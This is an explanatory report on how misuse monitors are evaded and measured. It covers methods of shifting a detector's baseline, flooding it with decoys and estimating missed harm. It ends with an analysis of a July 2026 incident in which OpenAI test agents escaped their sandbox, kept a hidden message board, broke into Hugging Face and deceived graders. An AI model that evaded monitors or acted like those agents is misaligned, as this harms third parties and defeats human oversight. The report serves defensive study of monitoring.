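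A threshold that adjusts itself to keep the number of alerts constant is dangerous during a flood. Suppose a company normally flags the 1,000 highest-scoring requests each day, and an attacker sends 9,000 requests designed to score very high. The threshold rises until only the attacker's decoys exceed it, and recall for everything else falls to almost zero. The company could avoid this by setting the threshold from an earlier period, or by limiting how many of the day's 1,000 alerts can come from one group of similar requests.

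### How small steps move a baseline

A baseline that never changes becomes inaccurate as a service grows. Scarfone and Mell call such a baseline a static profile and contrast it with a dynamic profile, which the detector adjusts constantly. An attacker can defeat a dynamic profile by starting with a little malicious activity and increasing it slowly enough that the detector treats it as normal.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an account's weekly traffic is more than 15% above the previous week's. An account that increases its traffic by 10% a week never triggers the alarm, even though its traffic after ten weeks is 2.6 times the starting level.

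In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) measured how adding traffic to the training data affects a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. They used records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. The detector applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to one week of traffic. It then flagged any traffic in the following week that these patterns could not explain. The researchers simulated an attacker who added traffic to one route during the training week so that large changes on that route would look normal, and they repeated this for each of the 144 routes.

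Without added traffic, the detector missed 3.67% of the simulated attacks. When an attacker who could see traffic on only one link raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28%. An attacker with complete knowledge of the network, including its future traffic, could raise the miss rate to 38%, but the researchers considered such knowledge unrealistic.

### The robust detector

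The researchers also built ANTIDOTE, a detector that is harder to shift. The original method finds directions with high variance. Variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme values can change the result greatly. ANTIDOTE instead finds directions in which the median distance from the median is large, the same robust measure of spread that reduces masking in a simple baseline. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians and assumes a Laplace distribution because the unexplained traffic had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

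In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) reports that ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attacks as the original detector at any given amount of added traffic. The detection rates below are based on these results.

| Traffic added during training | Original detector | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | Similar |
| 10%, attacker sees one link | 72% | About 86% |

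The robust detector therefore loses little performance when nobody is interfering, and recovers a little more than half of the lost detection when somebody is. But the researchers designed their attacks against the original detector. The attack that assumed complete knowledge was the most effective against the original and the least effective against ANTIDOTE, so an attacker who prepared for ANTIDOTE might do better. Nelson also found that adding a constant amount of traffic at random times was about as effective against ANTIDOTE as against the original, because it shifted about half of the data. Like the median, ANTIDOTE has limited robustness to contamination that common.

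Rubinstein and colleagues also tested slower attacks on the original detector, which was retrained every week without the data it had flagged the week before. When the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of attacks after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. Leaving out flagged data gave little protection, because at the slower rates the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. At 15% a week it rejected more at first, but after about a month it accepted most of it.

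For this test, the researchers generated artificial traffic with no long-term trend because the real traffic changed too much from week to week for the original detector to work consistently. That should have made attacks easier to detect. On a growing AI service, ordinary growth would make a slow attack harder to recognise.

### Limiting each source's influence

Kloft and Laskov analysed a simpler detector, which averages past events and flags any new event that is more than a fixed distance, the radius, from the average. If the detector stores 10,000 events and each new event replaces one equal to the average, an accepted event can move the average by at most 1/10,000 of the radius. If the detector keeps every event, the average becomes harder to move as the history grows. The table gives the approximate number of planted events needed to move the average if no other traffic arrives.

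| Shift in the average | Detector that remembers 10,000 events | Detector that starts with 10,000 and forgets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 10,000 | 17,000 |
| 3 radii | 30,000 | 190,000 |
| 5 radii | 50,000 | 1.5 million |

Nelson and Joseph had earlier found the exponential growth in the last column, and Kloft and Laskov showed that when the detector's memory is limited, the attacker's effort grows only in proportion to the shift. Unlimited memory is not a good solution, however, because the detector then also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes.

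Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic works better, since legitimate events pull the average back. Suppose 5% of accepted events come from the attacker, each as far out as the detector allows. However long the attacker continues, the average stops moving about 0.05 radii from the original centre, where the outward pull of 5% of a radius equals the pull of the other 95% of events back towards that centre. With 20% of the traffic, the attacker could shift the average by 0.25 radii, with 50% by one radius, and with 90% by nine. This simple calculation assumes that the detector accepts all legitimate events. Kloft and Laskov derive strict upper bounds on the attacker's gain, including for cases where the detector rejects some legitimate events, and report that experiments with real web traffic and attacks supported these bounds.

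A company could limit each account to 0.01% of the data used to learn the baseline while still processing all of its requests, so no one's service would slow down. An attacker would then need 500 accounts to supply 5% of the data. However, the baseline would underrepresent large customers, so ordinary changes in their traffic may look suspicious. They may need their own baselines.

The false-positive rate provides another check. As the average moves towards the attacker, legitimate events on the other side begin to fall outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed an attacker who has to keep false alarms below some limit to avoid being noticed. A company could stop relearning when false alarms rise and investigate the cause. Relearning automatically to remove the false alarms could finish moving the average to where the attacker wants it.

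A company might also want to know how much interference its detector can withstand. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the minimum number of events an attacker would need to plant to get an attack past several common kinds of detector. If that number is 20,000 and an account can contribute only 50 events a week, one account would need almost eight years to plant them all.

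### Frozen references and slow relearning

A frozen reference is a baseline from a fixed past period that the company has checked for known attacks and faults. In the earlier example, an account's traffic grows by 10% a week and the alarm threshold is 15%. The weekly baseline never raises an alarm, but a frozen reference raises one in the second week, when traffic is 21% above its starting level. The company can run both, using the weekly baseline to detect sudden changes and the frozen one to detect slow ones.

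Legitimate traffic growth will also exceed the frozen reference before long. Someone has to decide whether a product launch or new customers explain the increase, and then either approve a new reference or investigate. Splitting the increase by account helps because growth from thousands of customers is less suspicious than the same growth from twenty.

The company can also slow relearning instead of stopping it. Suppose it updates its baseline each week by moving it a fraction *w* of the way towards that week's traffic. If traffic rises by *d* every week, the gap between the traffic and the baseline settles at *d*/*w*. With a threshold of 15% of the original traffic, the largest steady rise that never causes an alarm is 15% × *w* a week. This is 15% a week if *w* is 1, so that each week's traffic becomes the new baseline, and 1.5% if *w* is 0.1.

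The drawback is a longer period of false alarms after a real change. If a product launch permanently raises traffic by 30%, the detector with *w* = 1 raises an alarm for one week and the detector with *w* = 0.1 does so for seven weeks, unless someone approves the change by hand. A company could also wait 30 days before adding any data to the baseline. This would not stop a patient attacker, but it would give investigators time to remove traffic from accounts they ban during the wait.

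### From networks to language models

Kloft and Laskov's detector and ANTIDOTE both analyze network traffic, and some of their assumptions do not hold for monitors of AI systems. A language model with fixed weights does not learn from the traffic it monitors, so an attacker cannot change how it scores requests by sending more of them. The risk returns if the company retrains the monitor on recent traffic or uses recent scores to set the threshold.

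Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector's current state exactly, because he can observe roughly the same traffic it learns from. Customers of an AI service normally can't read each other's conversations, which should make planning an attack harder. But a company shouldn't depend on that privacy, since an attacker can test the monitor by watching which of his own requests it blocks.

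One person's influence is also harder to estimate in an AI service. The attacker in the Abilene experiments could add traffic to a route but could not remove or delay anyone else's, and each link had a fixed capacity. No physical limit restricts how many accounts one person can open with an AI service. The bound on the baseline's movement is therefore only as reliable as the company's estimate of which accounts belong to the same person. Linking accounts too readily would make honest customers share a limit with strangers.

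## Measuring what a monitor misses

Reviewers can find out how many of a monitor's alerts are correct by reading them. To find out how much harm the monitor misses, they would have to read the traffic it did not flag, which is nearly all of it. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts from 10 million requests a day, and nine are correct. Those same alerts are consistent with a recall of 90%, if the monitor missed one harmful request, or 10%, if it missed 81.

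### The rule of three

If a share *p* of requests is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen requests contain no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Reviewers who find nothing harmful in *n* random requests can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that fewer than one in a million unflagged requests are harmful, reviewers would have to read 3 million of them and find no harm. At 1,000 a day, that would take more than eight years. After one day of finding no harm, up to 0.3% of unflagged requests could still be harmful, or about 30,000 a day. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful request they read. If they overlook 30% of them, as participants in the 2005 baggage-screening experiment did when targets were rarest, the limit rises to about 4.3/*n*.

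The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To certify Axelsson's required false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a company would have to test a monitor on 300,000 legitimate events without one false alarm. A monitor that barely met the requirement would fail this test 95% of the time. If a monitor flagged none of the 583 benign transcripts in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, its false-positive rate could still be 0.5%, or about 50,000 false alarms a day at 10 million requests per day. After launch, the company can measure the false-positive rate on its real traffic instead, but it can't measure recall that way.

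OpenAI faced these limits when it looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used an automated audit to examine about 700,000 sampled responses from GPT-5.4. They could rule out new kinds only if those kinds occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses. The rule of three would give a threshold of 0.0004%, but theirs was higher because they assumed that the audit needed ten examples to identify a new kind and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On a service with 10 million responses a day, a fault just below their threshold would occur almost 300 times daily.

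### Reading suspicious traffic more often

Reviewers find more of the missed harm if they concentrate on requests that scored just below the alert threshold. To keep the estimate of missed harm unbiased, the company weights each harmful request they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, a harmful request that had a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten.

In the first section's table of one million requests, the monitor flagged 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, leaving 100 among the 989,110 it did not flag. If reviewers read 2,000 of these unflagged requests at random each day, they find an average of 0.2 harmful ones a day. The next table instead splits the 2,000 reviews equally between requests with higher and lower scores.

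| Unflagged requests | Number | Harmful | Reviewed | Weight of each find | Average number found | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 10,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Lower scores | 979,110 | 20 | 1,000 | 979 | 0.02 | 20 |

Over many days, the estimate averages 100 missed requests, which is correct. But on 98% of days, reviewers find nothing in the lower-scoring group, so they estimate about 80 missed requests and a recall of 92%. On the other days, a single find adds 979 to the estimate and lowers the estimated recall to about 46%. By the rule of three, a day without a find in the lower-scoring group is compatible with about 2,900 harmful requests in that group, which would put recall at only 23%.

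Weighted sampling therefore measures near misses well, but not harmful requests that the monitor scores as completely ordinary. The company could improve the estimate by also using other information to choose requests, such as an agent's permissions or the score from a different kind of monitor. Every request must still have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group of requests that reviewers never read.

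### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, uses weighted sampling to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for more than a year. It gives each item the weight

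*w* = *C*^*ν* × (*s*^*γ* + *ε*)

where *C* is the number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant *ε* keeps items with very low scores in the running, and items without a score get a typical one. A language model then labels the sampled items using a written policy, and the system corrects for each item's chance of selection.

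With the same number of labels, samples that used risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples based on views alone. Labelling with a language model cost about 95% less than human labelling and took roughly a fifteenth of the time. Pinterest now measures violation rates daily instead of monthly or quarterly. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a violation rate from one week to the next.

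Changing the safety models should widen the margin of error but not bias the estimate, because the correction uses the actual chances of selection. When Pinterest updates a model, it checks this by comparing estimates based on the old and new scores.

An AI company could copy Pinterest's design but probably couldn't match its precision. To detect changes of 5% to 6.5%, Pinterest must find hundreds of violating items in each daily sample. A service with 10 million requests a day and a base rate of one in a million receives only ten harmful requests a day. Dobi and colleagues also keep the actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

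### Errors in the labels

Correct sampling does not remove errors in the labels. If a share *b* of items is truly harmful, and the labeller has a recall of *r* and a false-positive rate of *f*, then

measured rate = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*

With a true rate of 0.1%, a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the measured rate is 0.59%, six times too high. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

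*b* = (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

For rare harm, this correction depends heavily on *f*. If the company believes *f* is 0.5% but it is actually 0.4%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Measuring *f* to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 500,000 legitimate items with reliable labels. Pinterest prefers to leave its main figures uncorrected and watch for changes in *r* and *f*. Its language model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers', but that comparison does not measure *f*.

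False labels distort the estimate more when the weights are large. In the earlier example, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.5% of the lower-scoring requests as harmful would produce five false positives among the 1,000 it reads. At a weight of 979 each, they would add about 4,900 nonexistent misses to an estimate that should be 100. People could fix this with little work by rereading only the 18 or so requests a day that the labeller marked as harmful.

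Rereading those requests cannot find harm that the labeller failed to recognise. The labeller may miss a lot of it, because requests that got past the monitor are likely to be hard to judge. If the labeller recognises only 30% of the harmful requests that the monitor missed, the company will estimate 30 misses instead of 100 and a recall of 97% instead of 90%.

### Planted tests

A company can get around the rarity of misuse by planting known examples in its own traffic. If the monitor catches all 300 randomly chosen tests, the rule of three implies a recall of at least 99% on tests of that kind. The tests can also go through the whole pipeline, including the reviewers, as in this invented example.

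| Stage | Tests remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 200 |
| In the log | 198 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 172 |
| Opened by a reviewer in time | 140 |
| Recognised by the reviewer | 112 |

The monitor alone has a recall of 86%, but the whole system finds only 56% of cases (with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points). Late or missing reviews account for more of the missed cases than the monitor does, so it would make more sense to improve reviews first.

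The result applies to real misuse only if the tests resemble it. If 70% of real attacks are like the tests, a monitor that catches 90% of those and 20% of the rest has a true recall of 69%. The tests will not include attack methods that nobody at the company has thought of.

Artificial tests can also be easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish evaluations from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5% of real conversations. Many of the evaluations were recognisable from exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`. A monitor or reviewer that detects such signs may treat a test differently from a real attack.

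More realistic tests could add a harmful step to real agent runs. Williams and colleagues replayed the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents and used a language model to imitate tool responses. When a second model was shown a real and an imitated continuation, it mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original run, the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. The company must also make sure a planted attack cannot do damage, and must keep the tests out of its baselines and misuse statistics.

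### Comparison with independent reports

Customers, employees and outside researchers sometimes report misuse. The share of confirmed reports that the monitor had also flagged is an estimate of its recall. The capture–recapture method, which ecologists use to count animals, turns this into an estimate of the total number of cases:

total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ is the number of cases the monitor found, *n*₂ is the number people reported, and *m* is the number in both lists. With 90 cases from the monitor, 40 from reports and 30 in both, the estimated total is 120 and the monitor's estimated recall is 75%. The two lists contain 100 different cases, so about 20 would be in neither.

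The estimate assumes that people are equally likely to report a case whether or not the monitor flags it, but people and the monitor often find the same obvious cases. For example, if there are 200 cases, half obvious and half subtle, the monitor might find 90% of the obvious cases and 20% of the subtle ones, while people report 40% and 2%. On average, the monitor finds 110 cases, people report 42, and about 36 are in both lists. The company would estimate a total of about 127 cases and a recall of 87%, when the true recall is 55%.

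Dependence can also make the monitor seem worse than it is. If the monitor blocks an answer, nobody suffers any harm to report, so the lists overlap too little. The effect is similar when the company fails to match two records of the same case.

Some misuse may produce no independent reports. For example, a user who persuades a chatbot to write malware won't complain about it. Dobi and colleagues mention the same problem with users who seek out forbidden content, and they found only a weak correlation between measured violation rates and confirmed user reports. Having few reports also makes estimates of recall less certain. OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents flagged everything employees reported, but if there were ten such reports, its recall on reportable cases could still be as low as 74%.

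### Searching the logs after an incident

Once a company knows about an incident, it can search old logs for the same address, file or sequence of commands. This may uncover related cases that no one had noticed, which are useful as real examples of what monitoring missed. The company can also check at which stage the original evidence was lost.

Hindsight makes such evidence look clearer than it was. Suppose a stolen file went to an unfamiliar address at 3 a.m. A rule against nighttime transfers to unfamiliar addresses would have caught it, but might also have flagged 4,000 legitimate transfers that month. To test the rule fairly, the company should run it on all the traffic from that period and count every alert. It should also use the monitor and threshold it had at the time, since a newer monitor may have been trained on the incident.

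Williams and colleagues reported a retrospective success of this kind, in which their audit would have found GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking" before release. The model had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. Finding a behaviour is also easier than estimating its frequency. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. OpenAI's retrospective claim about the intrusion of July 2026 calls for the same caution.

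Even a careful search covers only incidents that someone discovered. Attacks that left fewer traces are less likely to be discovered, so a monitor's recall on known incidents is probably higher than on all incidents.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test. A prompt that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one on another attempt. The researchers measure this probability, *p*, for each test prompt and convert it to a score:

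*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value falls linearly as that value rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

In a simplified example, the tenth-highest probability among 1,000 test prompts is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. From the first to the second, −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If the line continues, every tenfold increase in prompts divides −ln *p* by another 1.5.

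| Prompts | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% |

Small probabilities also add up. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The researchers tested the method on four Claude models with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability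 among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which could be far below one in a billion, so an error of a factor of 50 may matter little in practice. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would cover six orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work at larger scales but did not test this. They also did not test what happens when real prompts differ in kind from the test prompts. A company could apply the method to a monitor by measuring the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer that the monitor fails to flag.

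### Later tests of the forecast

The method did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050 others, though that set was only about eight times as large.

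Such errors can occur when real traffic contains a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has a 13% chance of containing at least one such attack, and a set of 891 has a 94% chance. If the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no method of extrapolation can correct for the missing prompts. Jones and colleagues had a language model write all the prompts on each dangerous topic from a single instruction, so their sets may have contained fewer rare kinds of prompt.

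Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 with little change to the model. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a related forecast, on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. The researchers used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the risk of the other 70%. This is a much easier test, because the second group was only about twice as large and both groups probably included paraphrases of most of the original requests.

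In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures in steps instead of extrapolating. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, create variations that produce behaviour at least as extreme, and repeat. If each of four steps keeps a tenth of the prompts, the last group represents one prompt in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But their prompts are generated by turning random numbers into words, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often failures will occur in real use.

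## Missed and acted-on signals in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. Some agents got out through an internal server that supplied software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the break-in to July 11–13.

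METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in, and Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during it. Volume is one possible reason nobody stopped the agents sooner, but other explanations fit parts of the record better.

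### Warnings at OpenAI

On May 12, the agents began leaving each other notes on the package server, using a shared login that OpenAI had given them. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report describes no response to this, and agents went on using the board.

On June 27, a cybersecurity tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, a scan for open network connections. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent tries to exploit software. They also found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before and used them until July 4.

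Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use made the server fail. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and this time the responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to its developer, JFrog. But the evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon.

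One team had seen the first board in May, and responders had found it in June. But when the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents dealt with the outage, they either did not know about the board or did not understand what it meant.

OpenAI's report lists no alert between July 5 and July 19, a period that includes the whole break-in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

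At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the cybersecurity tool flagged unusual identity-related calls (requests about who has access to what). Responders connected them to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. Nobody had yet seen a link to Hugging Face, and these agents' activity was separate from the earlier break-in.

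The link emerged on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server while investigating. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21, having discovered it because of an alarm about something else.

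### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first statement, gives AI much of the credit for the detection. A language model sorts the company's security data to separate real signals from everyday noise, and correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. Combining weak evidence appears to have worked. However, July 11 was a Saturday, and the statement also mentions that Hugging Face had since improved its alerting so that a serious signal would page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

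Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27, and summaries of it differ on detection. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals, but nothing combined them during the attack, and the alerts were given too low a severity. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says that software did combine the signals but misjudged their severity and failed to page the on-call staff. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* agrees with ZenML on this point.

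ZenML's version is more likely to be right, because it fits both the first statement and the later change to paging. If so, the first statement was correct about how Hugging Face detected the intrusion but left out a delay between detection and response. None of the three summaries gives the length of this delay. It can't have been much longer than the agents' time inside, which was roughly two and a half days according to the timeline quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

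The summaries also disagree on smaller matters. Kaspersky says one key registered 181 devices on Hugging Face's network without triggering an alert, while noze says the agents could reach 181 devices already on the network. All three summaries rely on the same timeline, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face revised the timeline after publication, including its figure for the campaign's length.

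The timeline covers about 17,600 agent actions in about 6,280 clusters, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on an outside server that the agents had taken over, and matched them with its own records. About 4,900 of the actions took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so the total overstates the evidence available there. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions by noze's daily count, or about five a minute.

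Grouping reduced the material only by a factor of about three. One reviewer spending five minutes on each cluster would have needed more than 500 hours. Hugging Face had language models analyse the actions instead, and estimated in its first statement that this took hours, while the usual methods would have taken days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands, which look the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits them. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own machines. The agents had also disguised some of the evidence, which made it unreadable at first. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze.

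### Did volume hide the intrusion?

Hugging Face blames volume for much of the difficulty. Its responders had to connect thousands of weak signals while the agents kept trying new approaches, and the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of the failed ones, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. SANS, a security training organisation, says the early probes were each too weak to trigger escalation.

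Much of this noise, however, came from the agents rather than legitimate users, which makes the case closer to accidental flooding than to ordinary signal dilution. Failed attempts are evidence of an attack, and an alarm based on their number would detect a noisy attacker more easily than a quiet one. If a system normally blocks 20 requests of a given type a day, a day with 200 would stand out. Kaspersky notes that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts of one kind over several days without anyone reacting, and that security software often files blocked attempts as informational.

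Volume also can't fully explain what happened after Hugging Face's software had combined the signals. The hard part was done by then, and all that remained was to page someone. Volume may have contributed indirectly, since a company with many false alarms has a reason to set a high threshold for paging staff on a weekend. The published summaries do not give the number of other alerts that weekend, so this is a guess.

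People at OpenAI investigated the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19, so none of the three got lost in a queue. The volume of activity explains more about the preceding months, when the behaviour developed in training. After the intrusion, OpenAI searched its models' written reasoning in millions of past runs. During one training run of the model most responsible for the break-in, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Anyone who watched only the overall rate would have missed the change. This is the case's best example of an average hiding a signal, although milder misconduct, rather than legitimate work, hid it.

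### Gaps in coverage

OpenAI was not systematically looking for this change at the time. It had concentrated its monitoring of written reasoning on the coding agents its staff use, rather than on research workloads such as training and evaluation. The 99.9% coverage it reported in March applied only to internal coding traffic, so it did not mean that anyone was watching the ExploitGym agents.

Missing coverage therefore explains why OpenAI did not use the clearest evidence, the agents' own reasoning. OpenAI found that the models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the software that graded them. The missing coverage does not explain the response to the network alarms, which worked without that reasoning.

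Misconduct was also much more common inside ExploitGym than across OpenAI's traffic as a whole. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. Reviewers who knew this could have started with long runs on unsolved tasks, where even a mediocre monitor would have had reasonable precision. OpenAI calculated these figures only afterwards, but it could have identified the unsolved tasks earlier.

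### Legitimate tests that look like attacks

An agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack something, so a port sweep during such a test is weaker evidence of trouble than one from an office computer. When responders traced the June 27 sweep to ExploitGym, they may have felt this explained it. OpenAI does not say why the responders let the evaluation continue.

This resemblance explains well why the sweep alone might not have caused concern. It explains the decision as a whole less well, because the responders had also found the message board and the route to other parts of the network, neither of which the test called for. The agents' permitted attacks differed from the forbidden ones in their targets, and by June 27 the responders had some information about those targets.

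OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the behaviour. Its cybersecurity filters would have flagged the agents' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. But OpenAI had turned these filters off because ExploitGym is meant to measure hacking ability. The filters would presumably also have flagged agents that were doing the test as intended, so an alarm would have been weak evidence that an agent had left its sandbox.

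Another safeguard, auto-review, looks more useful here. A second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI does not report how many permitted actions it would have flagged.

### Failed escalation

Failed escalation fits more of the evidence than the other three explanations. The team that saw the message board in May and the responders who found it in June either did not get that information to the people who could have acted on it or did not convey why it mattered. In July, OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the same kind of evaluation within two days. Hugging Face's software apparently detected an attack but did not alert the people on duty.

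OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, though it says this is easier to see in hindsight. Before July, an agent that left notes on a package server may have looked like a curiosity or a common form of cheating. The responders of June 27 knew that agents were using a server in ways nobody had authorised. That was enough to justify a pause if it would cause little disruption, even though the responders could not know that a break-in at another company would follow two weeks later.

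The same evidence suggests that no single failure was the whole cause. If OpenAI had escalated every alert perfectly but still had no monitor on the agents' reasoning, it would probably have stopped the evaluation on June 27, but it might not have noticed that training was teaching the model to look for such routes.

### OpenAI's changes to monitoring and paging

OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning and actions of its models in every workload where they can use tools. It has extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. The monitors check for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI is also adding sensors to individual machines, shared monitoring of network activity and access rights across its research systems, and decoys that act as tripwires. SANS recommends decoys for such cases because agents cannot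 easily tell real credentials from fake ones.

The new paging system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page, and on rules for who can decide to pause, isolate or restart a system.

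On June 27, the responders let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule, staff must now have a good reason to let an evaluation continue. The port sweep was real and the agents were misusing the server, so the responders could hardly have dismissed the alert as false.

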